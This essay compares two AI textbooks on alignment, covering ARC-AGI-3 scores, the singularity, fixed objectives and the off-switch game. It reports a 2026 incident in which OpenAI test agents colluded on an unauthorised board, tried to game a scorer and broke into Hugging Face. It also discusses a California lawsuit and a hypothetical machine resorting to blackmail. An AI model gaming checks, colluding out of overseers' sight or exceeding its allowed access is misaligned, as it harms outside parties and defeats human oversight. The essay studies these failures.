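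Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9% on a setup that let it keep its earlier reasoning between requests, and it used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. In November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% on the second kind of setup, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

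Memory accounts for part of the difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) is about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which did badly at the benchmark's games even though it had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding mathematical problem. Its score tripled once it could retain its reasoning and condense long conversations.

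These results do not refute Poole and Mackworth's claim, because the agents learn each game by playing it. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an agent that tests its guesses with short runs of moves and keeps files of confirmed rules and rejected ideas. Nobody trains its network on the test games. Current models' training is not purely passive either. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, reasoning models do well in fields that give them exact feedback on whether an answer is correct, and developers spend heavily on programming environments that provide it.

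Poole and Mackworth's emphasis on agents with bodies has held up less well, since a language model can run experiments inside a game or a computer. There is less evidence about the physical world. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 on an early test of how well language models understand, plan and act there, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was impressed by GPT-6 Astra but still expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world (*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

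Poole and Mackworth also doubted that anyone could yet build an agent that handles all the hard values in their agent design space at once. They saw no intrinsic obstacle to human-level performance but thought researchers were combining the dimensions slowly.

Going from under 1% to 100% in eight months is not slow. GPT-6 Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them, an approach Poole and Mackworth might like. But the games are easy on some dimensions, because nothing changes until the player moves, there is only one player, and every game ends. The vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal* was harder on those dimensions, and the agent that ran it lost money, although newer models may do better. AI can now handle many more of the hard conditions at once than it could in 2023, but a perfect score on these games does not show that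 it can handle all of them.

Poole and Mackworth's forecast about checking has held up best. They wrote that people would have to evaluate generated output critically before using it for high-stakes decisions, unless it was provably correct. In 2023 that exception covered very little. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presented a proof by its models of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. It included a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Readers of such a proof only have to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. Medical advice and driving have no such exact statement to check against, so the exception has grown mainly in mathematics.

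Poole and Mackworth also expected AI to combine data with expert knowledge where data is scarce, a forecast that is harder to judge. For example, a standard medical vocabulary has about 100,000 terms for diseases and their causes, which makes about 5 billion pairs. For nearly all of these pairs, nobody in the world has both conditions, so no amount of patient data can show how they interact. Language models now draw on expert knowledge, but they get it largely by training on what experts have written, while Poole and Mackworth had in mind explicit hypotheses that match both the data and prior expectations.

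### The singularity

Poole and Mackworth think the singularity is hard even to define. In the claim that computers will become more intelligent than humans, "humans" could mean a random person answering questions about an unfamiliar culture, a world expert, or someone with access to the internet and other people. "Computers" could mean a single phone, the whole web without people, or the web with people. They see no clear difference between humans and computers in the broadest sense of each word.

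This is a good objection to imprecise claims, but researchers can avoid the problem by choosing one comparison. The ARC Prize Foundation, for example, measured AI against members of the public who were seeing a game for the first time. The danger also doesn't depend on the definition, because a system could do great harm without being more intelligent than people in every sense.

Exercise 19.4 asks students to argue for and against four propositions:

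- The singularity will never happen, because computers can never match human common sense.
- It has already happened, since an answer from Google is more trustworthy than one from a random person.
- It is meaningless, because people and computers together will always be more intelligent than either alone.
- It will happen within a few decades and make humans subservient to computers.

The second and third propositions depend heavily on the definition. The second compares a random person with a search engine, which is an easy contest for the machine, and the third assumes that people will always have something to add. Only the fourth is about danger, and it leaves out how computers would come to rule. None of the four involves a machine with the wrong goals, so a student could complete the exercise without thinking about the alignment problem. In their slides, *Predicting the future is perilous*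 (2023), Poole and Mackworth ask more directly whose values a superintelligent AI would use and whether superhuman AI is inevitable.

Some people predict a dystopia ruled by machines and others a world in which AI looks after everyone. Near the end of *Looking Ahead*, Poole and Mackworth write that the outcome "depends on the people who build the AI and those who regulate the AI". This is hard to deny, because people choose what to build and which objectives to give it. But good intentions are not enough, since the designer of the robot that puts the mail in the bin only wanted the mail delivered.

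## Russell and Norvig's view, and where the books disagree

Russell and Norvig blame accidents like the binned mail on how researchers have always set up the problem of AI. In *What Is AI?*, the first section of their textbook, they call this approach the standard model. People give a machine an objective, and the machine does whatever it expects will best achieve that objective. Economics, statistics and control theory rest on the same idea.

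The standard model suits chess, where the task comes with an objective, much better than it suits driving. A self-driving car whose only goal was safety would never leave the garage, much as Asimov's first law would stop a robot from fetching coffee. Somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, how far the car may annoy other drivers and how sharply it may brake. Russell and Norvig doubt that anyone can specify all of this correctly in advance.

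### Fixed objectives as the mistake

Russell came to this view gradually. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he recalls that the first edition of AIMA closed with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", which mentioned good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusion. By 2013 he thought that question was possibly the most important one facing humanity. In the preface to the fourth edition, Russell and Norvig say they no longer assume that a machine's objective is fixed and known.

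Russell and Norvig explain why in the opening chapter. A chess machine whose only objective is to win, and which can reason about the world beyond the board, might blackmail its opponent or take over extra computers to think with. They say such behaviour would follow logically from the objective and would not be "unintelligent" or "insane". Researchers can reset a machine in a laboratory and correct its objective, but they may not get that chance in the real world, where a more intelligent machine will do more damage.

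Russell and Norvig compare this to the story of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then turned his food and his family to gold. They also take seriously the worry that people could lose control of their future to superintelligent machines, much as gorillas lost control of theirs to humans. But they write that a takeover would be "the result of a design failure", because people design these machines. In an essay for OpenMind, Russell writes that machines are vanishingly unlikely to become evil spontaneously, and that trouble would most likely come from badly aligned objectives.

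Their remedy is a machine that tries to achieve people's objectives but is uncertain what those are. This uncertainty gives it a reason to act cautiously, ask permission and accept correction. Russell and Norvig admit that this research is at an early stage and that almost all the technical material in their book still follows the standard model, which chapter 1 describes as probably wrong in the long run.

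### The off-switch example

The main mathematical argument for uncertainty is the off-switch game, which Russell devised with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel. Hadfield-Menell discussed it on the podcast AXRP (2021). In the textbook's version, a robot, Robbie, could book an expensive hotel room for Harriet, who is busy. Robbie is uncertain how much Harriet would value the booking, and assigns equal probability to every value from −40 to +60.

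If Robbie books at once, the average value to Harriet is +10. If he proposes the booking and lets her veto it, she will refuse whenever the value is negative, so those cases count as zero. The value has a 60% chance of being positive, and then averages +30, so letting her decide is worth 0.6 × 30 = +18.

The same reasoning works for other probabilities. Let u be the value of the booking and P(u) Robbie's probability density for it. Booking at once is worth the integral of uP(u) over all values of u, while deferring to Harriet is worth the integral over positive values only. The difference is the average loss that her veto prevents, here 0.4 × 20 = 8. Asking is worthwhile as long as the time and trouble it takes reduce the value by less than this difference. If Robbie is certain that Harriet would like the booking, the difference is zero.

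In chapter 1, Russell and Norvig say that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off "if and only if" it is uncertain about the human objective. Some readers objected that a designer could reward a machine for being switched off, even if it was certain of the objective. Others replied that the theorem only concerns the incentive that comes from the machine's goal of satisfying Harriet, the human in the example. The reply is correct about the theorem, but the sentence in chapter 1 is too broad.

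A more serious objection is that the calculation assumes Harriet always judges correctly. Suppose she is wrong with probability e, whatever the booking is worth. Deferring is then worth 18(1 − e) − 8e, or 18 − 26e, which is better than booking at once only if she is wrong less than about 31% of the time.

That leaves plenty of room for mistakes, but less as Robbie learns. If he becomes confident that the value lies between −5 and +25, booking at once is still worth +10, but a perfect veto now raises this only to about +10.4. Robbie will then keep deferring to Harriet only if she is wrong less than 4% of the time. A confident machine may therefore ignore a fallible person, which is dangerous if its confidence is misplaced.

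The inventors of the game argue that a machine should be as uncertain about what a person wants as the evidence warrants. A machine with too little uncertainty will not defer, and one with no idea what people want cannot do anything useful. This is reasonable, but someone still has to build a machine with the right amount of uncertainty. Developers of current language models shape the models' behaviour through training, and do not normally specify explicit probabilities for what people want.

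### What each book covers

The two books cover many of the same ethical topics, including autonomous weapons, privacy, fairness, transparency and the future of work. Poole and Mackworth give whole sections to transport, sustainability and regulation. Russell and Norvig's chapter on ethics instead has sections on the limits of AI and on whether machines can really think, and then about twenty pages on ethics and safety.

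The chapter numbers depend on the printing, because the Global Edition puts some chapters in a different order. The table gives the closest matches.

| Topic | AIMA, US edition | AIMA, Global Edition | Poole and Mackworth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks and benefits | 1.5 | 1.5 | End of chapter 1 |
| Unknown preferences, including the off switch | 16.7 | 15.7 | 19.3 |
| Assistance games | Chapter 18 | Chapter 17 | 18.3, which refers readers to Russell |
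| Inverse reinforcement learning | 22.6 | 23.6 | 19.3 |
| Ethics and safety | Chapter 27 | Chapter 28 | Chapter 18 and section 13.10 |
| The future | Chapter 28 | Chapter 29 | Chapter 19 |

Russell and Norvig's last chapter has one section on the components of AI systems and another on architectures for combining them. Like Poole and Mackworth when they return to the agent design space, Russell and Norvig want to know how far existing techniques can be combined into something more general.

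The books differ more in how they connect ethics to the technical chapters. Poole and Mackworth attach a social impact section to every chapter, while Russell and Norvig turn uncertainty about preferences into problems that students can solve with decision theory and game theory, such as calculating when a robot should ask permission. Students who use Poole and Mackworth will probably know more about who could make a company build such a robot.

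### Can a machine infer what people want?

For high-stakes decisions, Poole and Mackworth want designers to use preference elicitation, which means asking the people affected what they want. In *Looking Ahead*, they write that preferences generally cannot be learned from data. They doubt inverse reinforcement learning because an observer rarely knows what someone would have done in other circumstances. The person may also regret what they did, or have changed their mind since. When a decision affects several people, they may want different things.

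Russell relies much more on behaviour. His essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* treats human behaviour as the source of a machine's information about preferences. But Russell and Norvig concede that it is hard to infer preferences from choices, because a complicated mind turns one into the other. For example, a chess player who makes a losing move did not want to lose. To interpret the move, a machine needs a model of how people make mistakes, and such a model is one answer to the problem of regret. Russell and Norvig also accept that people may not have consistent preferences, individually or as a group.

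Russell and Norvig have a better answer to the problem of unseen alternatives, the assistance game. In this game, the machine knows that it is uncertain and the person knows that the machine is learning, so the person can choose actions that teach it. Russell gives an example in slides for the Future of Life Institute (2019). Harriet values a paperclip at 49 cents and a staple at 51 cents, but the robot doesn't know this. She can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then chooses whether to make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

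Two staples are worth $1.02 to Harriet and one of each is worth only $1.00. But if she makes two staples, the robot infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 more, for a total of $46.92. If she makes one of each, it infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, for a total of $51.00. She does better by giving up two cents to teach the robot. This only works if each side understands what the other is doing, and someone who has just bought a household robot may well not.

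The robot in an assistance game can also ask questions, so Russell and Norvig don't have to choose between inference and elicitation. Poole and Mackworth's statement about data is too strong, because answers to questions are also data. Answers have some of the same faults as actions, since people can regret what they asked for and change their minds.

Conflicts between people are harder to resolve. Russell's slides cite a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If everyone has the same beliefs about the future, a plan that can't be made better for one person without making it worse for another maximises a weighted sum of people's preferences. Suppose plan A is worth 10 to Ann and nothing to Ben, while plan B is worth 6 to each. If the two weights add up to 1, plan A has the higher weighted sum when Ann's weight is above 0.6. The theorem does not determine her weight. Poole and Mackworth's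 demand for a fair and transparent way of combining preferences is largely a demand for an acceptable way to choose the weights.

Changing preferences are a problem for both pairs of authors, because a machine may cause the change. In *Human Compatible*, Russell argues that social media algorithms that maximise clicks learn to alter users so that their clicks become easier to predict. Watching or asking these users would then give a misleading picture of what they originally wanted.

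An experiment could settle part of this dispute, though none can determine how much weight Ann should get. Researchers could build one system that learns from people's past behaviour, one that asks them questions and one that does both. They could then compare how well each predicts people's choices in unfamiliar situations, and ask the same people months later whether they still approve of those choices. If behaviour added little to the answers, that would support Poole and Mackworth.

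### Would common sense be enough?

Poole and Mackworth describe the dangerous paperclip machine as one without common sense, whereas Russell and Norvig think a sensible machine with a bad objective would still be dangerous. An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence on this question. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

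*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many of the agents on the board had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer.

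Hugging Face thought the agents were trying to get the test answers, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. On either account, the agents were pursuing a better score rather than the purpose of the test.

This favours Russell and Norvig's view, because agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. Knowing more about what OpenAI wanted might not have stopped them. Poole and Mackworth say that common sense includes being ready to react to the unexpected, but the agents were very good at this, and it made them more dangerous.

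Poole and Mackworth could answer that the agents also showed poor judgement. The agents had found a way to produce the required answers within hours, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they got them. If they had understood the scorer better, they would have had less reason to attack Hugging Face, but they could still have cheated. At least one agent refused to join after judging the activity malicious. If common sense includes acting on that judgement, it would remove much of the danger, but then it also includes the good values that the alignment problem is about.

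The investigation had limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove confidential information, though the investigators say that, apart from removals they noted, nothing important to their conclusions was taken out. They also relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts.

The technology news site The Decoder reports that METR has called for investigators to find out whether particular reinforcement learning runs rewarded this kind of behaviour. Researchers could also give the same impossible tasks to two versions of a model inside a secure system, one trained with the suspect rewards and one without. They could tell some agents of each version plainly that cheating is unwelcome. If the reminder stopped the cheating, the agents probably hadn't understood that it was unwelcome. If only the change in training stopped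 it, Russell and Norvig's explanation would be much more plausible.

### Designers, companies and regulators

The last disagreement is whether the outcome depends mainly on technical design or on the people who build and regulate AI. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, and blames a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety.

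No court has yet judged these allegations, but they closely match Poole and Mackworth's worries about companies. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reported. OpenAI also said it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. Bonta rejected the idea that "we can pass off the blame to machines", according to Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*.

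Russell and Norvig could cite the agents' instructions in support of their view. The broadcaster KQED reported that the models "were told to hack" but not to break into another company's servers. An agent that was uncertain what OpenAI wanted would have had a reason to stop and report that its task was impossible. However, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and even for a well-designed agent, deferring to a person is only useful if the company pays for enough supervisors to answer.

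An OpenAI spokesperson said the lawsuit singled the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If every laboratory has the problem, one company's culture cannot be the whole cause, which seems to support the technical explanation. But the laboratories also compete, so they may all be under the same pressure to take risks.

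The lawsuit also tests Poole and Mackworth's faith in regulation. Bonta is relying on California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and acted only after the attack. He is asking for up to $2,500 for each proven violation of the unfair competition law by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalty would be only $400,000, though it could count violations differently. Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, which could matter much more than the penalties.

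Experiments could help test the two explanations. Researchers could run the same agents in a properly isolated and monitored system, and run differently trained agents in a copy of the flawed system. If isolation alone prevented the harm, that would support Poole and Mackworth's explanation. Russell and Norvig's would gain support if the retrained agents behaved well even in the flawed system. If both changes worked, the dispute would be about why companies had not made them. Internal documents from the lawsuit could show whether OpenAI's managers knew about cheap precautions and decided against them. The managers could not have chosen a finished version of Russell and Norvig's alternative, because nobody has built one.
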